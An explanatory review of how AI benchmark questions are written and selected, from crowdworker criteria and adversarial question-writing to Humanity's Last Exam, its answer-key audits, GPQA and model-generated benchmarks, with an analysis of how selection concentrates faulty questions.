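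The baseline group had the same basic instructions throughout. For the other two groups, linguists looked for shortcuts and gaps in each round's examples and wrote new rules for the next round. They banned words that gave away the label, such as those that appeared mostly in contradictions. They also offered optional challenges for a bonus of 5 to 10 cents, such as writing a statement that shares no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the passage. One of these groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

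A model trained on MultiNLI scored 84% on the baseline group's examples in the first round, before there were any new rules, and 87% after five rounds. Its score stayed at 82% on examples from the group with changing rules, and fell from 86% to 84% on those from the group that also had the chatroom. So the baseline examples became easier over time, while the others did not. The rules may have helped mainly by stopping workers from settling into habits.

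The harder examples passed validation less often, at 89.8% with the rules and 91.4% with the chatroom, compared with 93.7% for the baseline. The rules raised the cost of an example by 31%, from about 38 cents to 50 cents, including the linguists' time. The chatroom brought the increase to 59% without any measurable benefit.

Workers attempted the optional challenges in only 21% to 29% of examples and tended to avoid abstract ones, such as drawing on background knowledge. In an exit survey, more than half of the respondents who had been offered challenges said they would have done more of them for higher pay.

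### A checklist that failed

Workers may ignore a list of criteria, as Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) learned while building another dataset, *QASC*, whose science questions were meant to require combining two facts. For example, uneven heating of air produces wind, and wind can produce electricity, so uneven heating of air can be used to produce electricity. The question must not mention wind, or the connection would be too obvious.

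At first, one worker used a simple checklist to write the question and its answer, and another wrote wrong options that fooled the team's question-answering systems. Quality was low in both tasks. Khot and colleagues believe that the checklist was not enough to prevent unreasonable questions, and that the second worker was too far removed from the first one's thinking to write good options.

They then combined the two tasks, added many examples, and had a program check each step immediately. For example, a worker might start with "pesticides cause pollution" and find "air pollution harms animals". The program accepts the conclusion "pesticides can harm animals" but rejects "pollutants can harm animals", because the conclusion should leave out pollution, the idea that connects the two facts. The worker can fix a rejected conclusion before writing a question based on it.

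Khot and colleagues believe these changes let workers produce many questions of consistent quality. But they made the changes together, so we can't tell whether the checks, the examples or the combined task helped most. The final task also included two live models, and at least one wrong option had to fool one of them. Workers who fooled both earned 25 cents on top of the usual $1.25. QASC is therefore evidence that immediate checks can make criteria work better, but not that criteria can replace an adversary.

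### Prescribing the type of question

A benchmark builder can ask writers for particular types of question instead of describing a good question in general. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020), in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, had each worker write nine questions about a text, one of each type. Three types could be answered from the text: facts, the order of events, and who a character was. Five types, such as why something happened or how long it probably took, required some knowledge of the world. The last type had to be unanswerable. The resulting dataset, QuAIL, has about 15,000 questions on 800 texts.

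Text Machine Lab's *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020) reports that crowdworkers "really do not want to write diverse questions". They kept returning to simple questions about facts. When the form called for questions that required working out whom a pronoun referred to, about a quarter of the questions they wrote just asked who had done something. Unanswerable questions could be of any type, but most also asked about facts or characters.

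The team tried two remedies. For the fiction texts, computer science students corrected the workers' questions. For the other texts, the form accepted a question only if it contained a suitable keyword, such as "before" or "after" for the order of events. The automatic check was faster, and the team noticed that fewer people submitted nonsense or copied the examples. But it could still accept unsuitable questions. For example, "What did Elin do before the ferry closed?" contains "before", but a reader can answer it by finding a single fact.

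In samples of 180 questions, 11.1% of the questions corrected by students had a faulty answer, usually because more than one option was right. The figure for the automatic check was 16.7%. Rogers and colleagues put the share of questions of the wrong type at 11.7% for the students and 6.7% for the automatic check, but Text Machine Lab reverses the two figures.

Mixing question types caused another problem, because a type that is clear on its own may become ambiguous alongside others. When two volunteers answered questions of all nine types together, their agreement with the writers was only 0.60, and only 0.25 on the unanswerable questions. Removing the questions that required world knowledge raised agreement on the unanswerable ones to 0.83. Readers apparently didn't know when to guess and when to choose "not enough information".

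Nangia and colleagues found that QuAIL's questions were harder for models than those from any of the study's four groups. They suggest that slightly restricting what workers can ask makes questions harder, though QuAIL also used different kinds of text.

### Unanswerable questions with a trap

For *SQuAD 2.0*, the second version of the Wikipedia dataset, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018, *Know What You Don't Know*) told workers to write only one type of question. Each question had to seem relevant to a paragraph but could not be answerable from it, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For the Orrin passage, a worker might ask, "What did Elin turn the boat into?" A careless reader would answer "a café", but Mara, not Elin, turned the boat into one.

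Rajpurkar and colleagues describe these questions as adversarial, but the workers had no model to fool. Instead, they followed criteria that specified how the questions should mislead. They also saw ordinary questions about the same paragraph, so that they could make theirs look similar.

The dataset combines 53,775 of these questions with answerable ones from the first version. The best model tested in 2018 had an F1 score of 66.3, which was 23.2 points below the human score of 89.5. On the first version, the same type of model had scored 5.4 points below people. Unanswerable questions generated by a program were much easier. The best score on a mixture containing them was at least 83.0, compared with 67.6 on the matching part of *SQuAD 2.0*.

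In a sample of 100 questions that were supposed to be unanswerable, 93 were. When people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers were exactly the plausible answer the worker had in mind, and the same was true of models.

A specific criterion thus produced a large gap without an adversary, but it did so by testing a new skill. Models trained on the first version had never needed to decide whether a question had an answer. This approach works only if the builder can identify a missing skill and describe it to workers.

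### Adding a live model to the criteria

In a follow-up to Nangia and colleagues' trial, Sugawara and colleagues asked whether harder passages lead to harder questions. They used passages from seven sources, from children's stories to graduate-level exams. Passage length and language difficulty each had at most a tiny effect on the human-model gap. Among questions on which people agreed, those about the children's stories had the largest gap, 21.1 points, compared with 14.8 for the graduate-level passages.

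This makes it less likely that QuAIL's questions were harder than those of Nangia and colleagues only because of its texts, though the seven sources did not include blogs or personal stories like QuAIL's.

The study also comes closest to directly comparing criteria with an adversary. Workers first had to answer exam questions and write two questions of their own, which the researchers graded with a rubric much like the earlier one. The researchers then randomly assigned those who passed to write with or without a live model. Both groups had detailed criteria and examples and earned $2 a question. Workers with the model got another $1 if they fooled it.

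| | Criteria only | Criteria and a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions | 92.0% | 88.7% |
| Questions on which both validators agreed with the writer | 68.7% | 62.7% |
| Human accuracy on those questions | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Average accuracy of eight other models | 85.2% | 70.5% |
| Human-model gap | 8.8 | 21.5 |

Adding the adversary more than doubled the gap, even for models that workers had not tried to fool, while the share of valid questions fell by about 3 points. But the process also discarded many easy questions, because workers whose question failed to fool the model had to try again, and could submit an unsuccessful one only after three attempts. This could widen the gap even if trying to fool the model didn't change what workers wrote. Only 49 writers produced the whole dataset, so a few good ones could also have affected the comparison.

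The writers in the group without the model were selected with a graded writing test, but their questions still had a gap of only 8.8 points. That is close to RoBERTa's 8.4 points on similarly clear questions from Nangia and colleagues' baseline group, whose writers took no such test. This suggests that testing writers once doesn't replace repeated feedback, but the two studies used different models and passages.

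### Criteria and adversarial framing compared

At least up to 2023, no trial seems to have directly compared writers given only criteria and training with writers told only to fool a model. The studies above still show how the two approaches differ.

Most of the effort of training comes at the start, whereas having to fool a model makes every question harder to finish. After six or seven hours of training, workers could keep writing without having to try again each time a question failed to fool the model.

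Hannan and colleagues claim that workers skip long directions, but this may apply mainly to badly paid tasks. Nangia and colleagues aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, and 150 people completed their tutorial. In Parrish and colleagues' exit survey, 85% of workers who had the changing rules but no chatroom found the task more enjoyable than usual, compared with 68% of the baseline group. However, workers who disliked the rules may have left before the survey.

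Which approach is cheaper depends on the size of the dataset. Workers fooled the model nearly three quarters of the time, so with the $1 bonus, the adversarial questions of Sugawara and colleagues cost about $2.70 each, compared with $4.23 for questions from workers trained by experts. But if the trained workers had written 10,000 questions, each would have cost about $2.14, by the earlier estimate.

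Criteria give a builder more control over content if someone enforces them. Otherwise, workers tend to write whatever is easiest. Workers who have to fool a model tend to write whatever it does badly on, and Sugawara and colleagues saw more questions about numbers. Even careful grading can have side effects. In the expert group of Nangia and colleagues, 15% of questions were generic ones such as "What is the main point of the passage?", compared with 3% in the baseline group. These questions score well for close reading because they require the whole passage. The workers who faced a live model in the later study also wrote more generic questions. A builder who notices this can add a rule against it, as the linguists did every week, whereas with an adversary, any generic question that fools the model still gets through.

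Training had little effect on validity. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, 94.9% of the expert group's questions passed validation, compared with 95.8% of the baseline group's. Graders used a rubric to judge whether a question was ambiguous, so workers had a reason to avoid ambiguity. Workers who try to fool a model get credit for any question it gets wrong, even an ambiguous one. People still disagreed more about the expert group's questions, with agreement of 0.67 compared with 0.81 for the baseline group's.

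Finally, using criteria avoids tying a benchmark to one model's weaknesses, but doesn't guarantee that the questions will be hard for any model. UnifiedQA answered 92.5% of the expert group's clearest questions correctly, which left little room to measure progress. Builders who rely on criteria need to test models on each batch of questions, as Parrish and colleagues did, or they may pay for the whole dataset before discovering that it is too easy.

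## Paying experts to stump frontier models: Humanity's Last Exam and its successors

In *Beat the AI*, crowdworkers claimed to fool the model with about half of their questions. A year later, workers fooled a stronger reading model less than 2% of the time. To fool a model, a writer has to know an answer that the model doesn't, which becomes difficult for people without special training once models know more than they do. Leading models were soon scoring above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium.

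The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, asked specialists for questions at the limits of their fields. They released the result, Humanity's Last Exam, in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. One question describes a small bone in the tail of a hummingbird and asks how many paired tendons it supports. The answer is a single number that few people outside bird anatomy would know.

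### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The writers had to meet written criteria and stump live models. Each question had to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and original, with an answer that a web search would not turn up. Answers had to be short and easy to check, which ruled out open-ended questions and matters of opinion. Writers also submitted a detailed solution, called the rationale, along with their name and institution.

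GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 then tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without an image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model that tried it got it wrong. Multiple-choice questions, which had at least five options, could still pass if one model got them right, because it might have guessed.

Without this allowance, lucky guesses would have eliminated many hard questions. Suppose that six models know nothing about a question with five options and guess independently. All six are wrong only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the time, but at most one is right 66% of the time. (Real models tend to make the same guesses, so these figures are rough.)

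When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the guidelines encouraged writers to change details such as the number of options. This guards against lucky correct answers, but it also lets a writer keep adjusting a question until the models fail. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, some questions will pass only because the writer tried often enough.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then graded each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. That left about 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at the first release.

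After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The public set now has 2,500 questions. The organisers keep a private set to check whether a model does well only on questions its developers could have seen.

The prizes totaled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Unlike the crowdworkers who earned 15 cents whenever BERT was wrong, these writers earned money for fooling the models only if people also liked the question.

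However, the reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. The organisers did not expect them to verify the whole rationale, and the reviewing rules in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a five-minute limit. If a question takes a specialist hours to solve, a reviewer can notice vague wording in five minutes but probably not a wrong answer.

### Low scores that rose quickly

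On the final public set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Question writers had been trying to stump these same four models, so low scores were partly guaranteed, as the organisers acknowledge. The scores were above zero because models can guess correctly or answer differently on another attempt.

DeepSeek R1, which was not used to select the questions, scored 8.5% on those without images. The questions were therefore hard for more than the models they were chosen to stump, although being one of those models may have lowered o1's score slightly.

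Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, did not predict how long the exam would stay hard. In Scale AI's announcement, he recalled that the best model had at first scored below 10% on a 2021 mathematics test, and that scores passed 90% three years later. On the new exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%, though their developers could have seen the public questions. By February 2026, the best score in one comparison was about 40%.

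### How selection concentrates faulty questions

How far selection raises the share of faulty questions, as it did in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of submitted questions that are faulty, m the share of faulty questions on which the model is marked wrong, and a the share of sound questions that it answers correctly. The faulty questions that survive make up em of all submissions, and the sound ones (1 − e)(1 − a). The faulty share of the survivors is therefore

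em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The table uses invented inputs, with 5% of submissions faulty and the model marked wrong on 95% of those:

| Sound questions the model answers correctly | Faulty share of the surviving questions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 83% |

The writers are equally careful in every row, and only the model is better.

Requiring several models to fail has a similar effect, with a now being the share of sound questions that at least one model in the panel answers correctly. If six models each answered 40% of the sound questions, and their successes were independent, only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of those questions would stump all six. The panel would then remove as many sound questions as a single model that answers 95% of them. Real models' successes overlap more than this, but a varied panel still removes more sound questions than any one of its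 members. Using several models may make a test fairer to each of them, but it also makes checking the answer keys more important.

Keeping only the questions a model is marked wrong on multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound questions by m/(1 − a), where m is the share of faulty questions it is marked wrong on and a is its accuracy on sound ones. If m and a are both 95%, the ratio rises 19-fold, so a pool that was 5% faulty becomes half faulty. To bring the share back to 5%, reviewers would have to catch about 95% of the faulty questions without rejecting any sound ones. If they caught 80%, a sixth of the remaining questions would still be faulty.

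Nobody knows what share of the submissions to Humanity's Last Exam was faulty. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts were faulty, and the models were marked wrong on 95% of those, then about 3,300 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 26%, would have been faulty. This is only an illustration, since many attempts may have been versions of the same question, but it shows how reviewers might have faced many faulty questions even if the writers rarely made mistakes.

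### The audits of the answer key

FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 using human reviewers and AI-assisted analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading based on the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

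The organisers' 2026 paper gives lower figures. Before the release, the organisers twice recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organisers, writers and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The first audit found that some kinds of question were often imprecise, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and the organisers removed or revised similar ones. After the second audit, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set's answers. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

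A separate review by several experts found disagreement on about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The organisers favour the lower number because a single reviewer can be mistaken. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence needed to confirm an answer, such as a decades-old paper.

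They also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option listed, so an outside reviewer who looks for the best possible answer may object unfairly. They add that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and may not appear in the literature. This last defence is hard to reconcile with the organisers' description of the exam's answers as easily verifiable, because a checker has to trust the writer if an answer depends on one laboratory's unpublished experience.

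Even if only 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, as the organisers estimate, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 85%. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, partly so that researchers can move to it when models approach that ceiling.

### What changed after corrections

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions for *HLE-Verified*. Experts judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately, and several frontier models attempted each question eight times. The researchers found 668 items sound without changes. For faulty items that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and other experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised items. The researchers labelled the remaining 689 uncertain because they lacked the knowledge or evidence to check them.

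These counts don't mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. An item with a correct answer and a flawed rationale counts as revised, although the rationale plays no part in scoring. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers compared results on questions without images, and separately on those whose wording or answer they had changed:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
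|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Developers have released stronger models since, so the table doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

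For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If their scores on the other questions stayed the same, the researchers must have changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions without images.

The changed questions were also relatively easy. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly once they were repaired, but only about 24% of the rest of the exam, by the same calculation. GPT-5.2 answered 52% and about 40%, respectively. Selecting questions that models got wrong would produce this gap, because an easy question could get through if its answer key was wrong, but a sound question had to be hard.

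One example is a question about a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the larger model would accept a proposal if the same model played both roles. In theory it always accepts, but the answer key gave a lower rate because of tiny numerical differences in how the hardware does the calculations. A model that gave the textbook answer was marked wrong and would have counted as stumped.

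The corrections may overstate what models know. Zhai and colleagues used models to find questions where the answer key was suspect and to suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but they had looked hardest at questions where the models disagreed with the key, so they were less likely to notice a mistake that the question writer and the models shared.

The corrections raised every model's score by 8 to 12 points but changed the ranking only by separating Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, which had been tied. The faulty questions had also made models look overconfident, because a model that is sure of a right answer seems badly calibrated if the answer key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

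The faults differed by subject. Among the mathematics and biology items that did not pass the first check, more than 92% had sound questions, but over a third had wrong answers. The writers and reviewers were evidently better at avoiding ambiguous questions than at getting the answers right. In engineering and the humanities, the researchers couldn't determine whether about two thirds to three quarters of the problematic items were right or wrong.

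### Making a person the adversary

*GPQA*, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, asked experts to write questions that would stump people instead of models. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Writers earned more when other specialists in their field agreed with their answer and when skilled people from other fields got it wrong. Those from other fields could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a question on average, but answered only 34% correctly. Specialists in the field scored 65%.

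Unlike a reward for stumping a model, this reward discourages faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, the outsiders may fail the question, but the specialists will also disagree with the writer, who then loses part of the bonus. Requiring the specialists to agree with the writer also removes some sound questions, because the specialists sometimes made mistakes. Rein and colleagues report that the specialists' score would be 74% without the clear mistakes they recognised afterwards.

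Keeping only the questions that human outsiders miss also raises the share of faulty questions much less than keeping only those that a strong model misses. Suppose again that 5% of submissions are faulty, and that outsiders and the model each miss 95% of those. If outsiders answer 34% of the sound questions correctly, the faulty share rises from 5% to about 7%. If the model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, it rises to 50%, because far fewer sound questions are kept. The specialists' check then removes some of the faulty questions that outsiders missed.

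The drawback is that a question can be hard for a well-educated outsider but easy for a model that has learned from the specialist literature, so the procedure does not guarantee low scores for models. The best system that Rein and colleagues tested, based on GPT-4, scored 39%, already slightly above the outsiders.

The questions nevertheless remained useful for almost three years. Researchers often use only the Diamond subset, the questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders missed. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index. It called the test "exceptional" but said models had saturated it. GPQA had not selected questions because a particular model failed them, so newer models could not have scored higher merely by avoiding one older model's mistakes.

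### Asking linguists for errors that native speakers would notice

A question can take expertise to write but not to answer. For M-GATE, the grammar benchmark in 30 languages, linguists wrote sentences that depend on features English lacks. Burkert and colleagues give the example of a Finnish word whose suffix breaks the rule that certain vowels can't occur together. A Finnish child would notice the mistake, but a model that writes fluent Finnish may accept it.

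Because the linguists kept only the hardest sentences, M-GATE has the same selection problem as Humanity's Last Exam. Burkert and colleagues tried to reduce the number of disputable answers before anyone wrote a sentence. They chose languages with a widely accepted standard, settled spelling and an institution that codifies the grammar, and whose educated native speakers broadly agreed on which sentences were grammatical.

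These criteria excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. Cusco Quechua and Guarani were borderline, and their speakers may dispute some of the judgments. In effect, Burkert and colleagues lowered e, the share of faulty submissions, by avoiding topics on which competent people disagree. They acknowledge that this favours languages with strong institutions, so a builder who needs to cover contested languages can't use this approach.

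Models were more likely to accept an ungrammatical sentence than to reject a grammatical one. This matters for anyone who uses a model to check documents, because missed errors are harder to notice than false alarms. But part of the pattern may come from how the items were selected. If linguists found it easier to write ungrammatical sentences that models accept than grammatical ones that models reject, the hardest items would mostly be ungrammatical sentences.

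### Letting models write the questions

Specialists are expensive and can't produce a new exam every few months, so some researchers have asked models to write the questions. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models, plus two others for one dataset, write questions about computer science, mathematics, medicine and people's mental states. Each model received a summary of the topics an existing benchmark covered, along with quotas for difficulty, format and adversarial questions, which were meant to exploit models' weaknesses.

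Whether a question was meant to be adversarial was separate from how much reasoning it required, so an adversarial question could be simple but misleading, and an ordinary one could take many steps. A panel of at least ten models then answered the questions. To measure whether the adversarial questions worked, the researchers removed any questions that were invalid or couldn't be scored, then compared strong models' performance on the adversarial and ordinary ones. A model therefore couldn't succeed as a writer just by producing unanswerable questions, as long as the checks caught them.

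Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed the checks. The share that failed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. Two people examined about 150 questions, but the checks were mostly automatic, with programs comparing answers and models looking for ambiguity or wrong answer keys. Models that share a misconception could therefore approve a wrong key.

Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, or how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Writers with more invalid questions tended to produce questions that discriminated less, with a correlation of about −0.62. The researchers suggest that many sets of questions look hard because they are ambiguous or invalid. That would fit the experience with Humanity's Last Exam, but the evidence is weak. The correlation is based on only six writers, and it shrinks to −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both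 measures.

Skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with skill at writing them (0.37). Most of the writers were small, inexpensive models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Benchmark builders who want a model to write questions should still test how well it writes them, rather than simply choosing the model with the best exam scores.

### When people can no longer check the answers

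If models keep improving, even specialists may be unable to write questions that stump the models or to confirm the answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "post-comprehension regime". People would also be unable to tell whether a question is difficult or just ambiguous.

Their proposed solution relies on the fact that it is often much easier to check one alleged error than a whole solution. A person who can't judge a 50-page proof may still be able to see that a particular step doesn't follow from the one before, or that a counterexample refutes a claim. In the researchers' test of the method, eight language models set mathematics problems for one another:

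1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for errors in the answer and for signs that the question is ambiguous or contradictory. The question is dropped if even one objection holds up.
2. A second model answers the question. The first model either accepts the answer or objects to a specific part of it.
3. If there is an objection, the two models may debate it, and a panel of other models votes. People decide only when the vote isn't unanimous, and they examine only the disputed point.

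An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. The second model wins if its answer meets this standard, and the first wins if the second gives up or makes an error that the first can demonstrate. Neither wins if the question is found to be faulty. In the crowdworkers' games, a writer could benefit from an ambiguous question if the checks missed it. Here other models can avoid a defeat by exposing the ambiguity, which makes the question invalid.

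To turn the results into scores, Marro and colleagues estimate the chance that a model's answer survives as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ))),

where β is the answering model's skill, α is the first model's skill at setting hard questions and exposing mistakes, δ is how much harder the particular question is than that model's usual ones, and e is the base of natural logarithms. Each model therefore gets one score for answering and another for challenging others. The difficulty of a question comes from the results, so no person has to estimate it in advance.

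The scores were stable under resampling and correlated with scores on human-written benchmarks. The ranking also remained consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which is encouraging for a future in which people are the weaker judges.

But a surviving answer can still be wrong. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that stronger critics might find errors that these models missed. A person reviews an answer only if a critic objects to it and the judges disagree, so a wrong answer survives if all the models miss the error. The method also depends on errors that can be pointed out in isolation, so it suits mathematics and programming better than history, where a dispute may be about how to weigh many sources.

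### Staying useful for longer

Keeping questions secret is a popular way to protect a benchmark. M-GATE's test questions are private, and Artificial Analysis gave private tests more weight when it dropped GPQA Diamond. However, Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts saturated more slowly, while secrecy hardly helped. Secrecy can keep a developer from training a model on the answers, but the model may still become able to work them out.

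Expert-curated questions can be about familiar subjects. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 prompts that people can easily answer. They selected the initial prompts using three written criteria: the task had to be simple and relatable, and a frontier model's failure on it had to be surprising. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

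The five best models of November 2026 answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, so by the usual measure the test was nearly saturated when it appeared. Kelly and colleagues made it harder by grouping the prompts into families of four related tasks and scoring models on how often they succeeded consistently within a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

Most of that drop comes from requiring more than one success. A model with a 97% chance on each of four independent attempts would succeed on all of them 89% of the time. Still, the stricter measure separates the best models better, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, and it doesn't select questions that are more likely to be faulty. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Crowdworkers in 2021 had also fooled models with questions that required counting and noticing small details.
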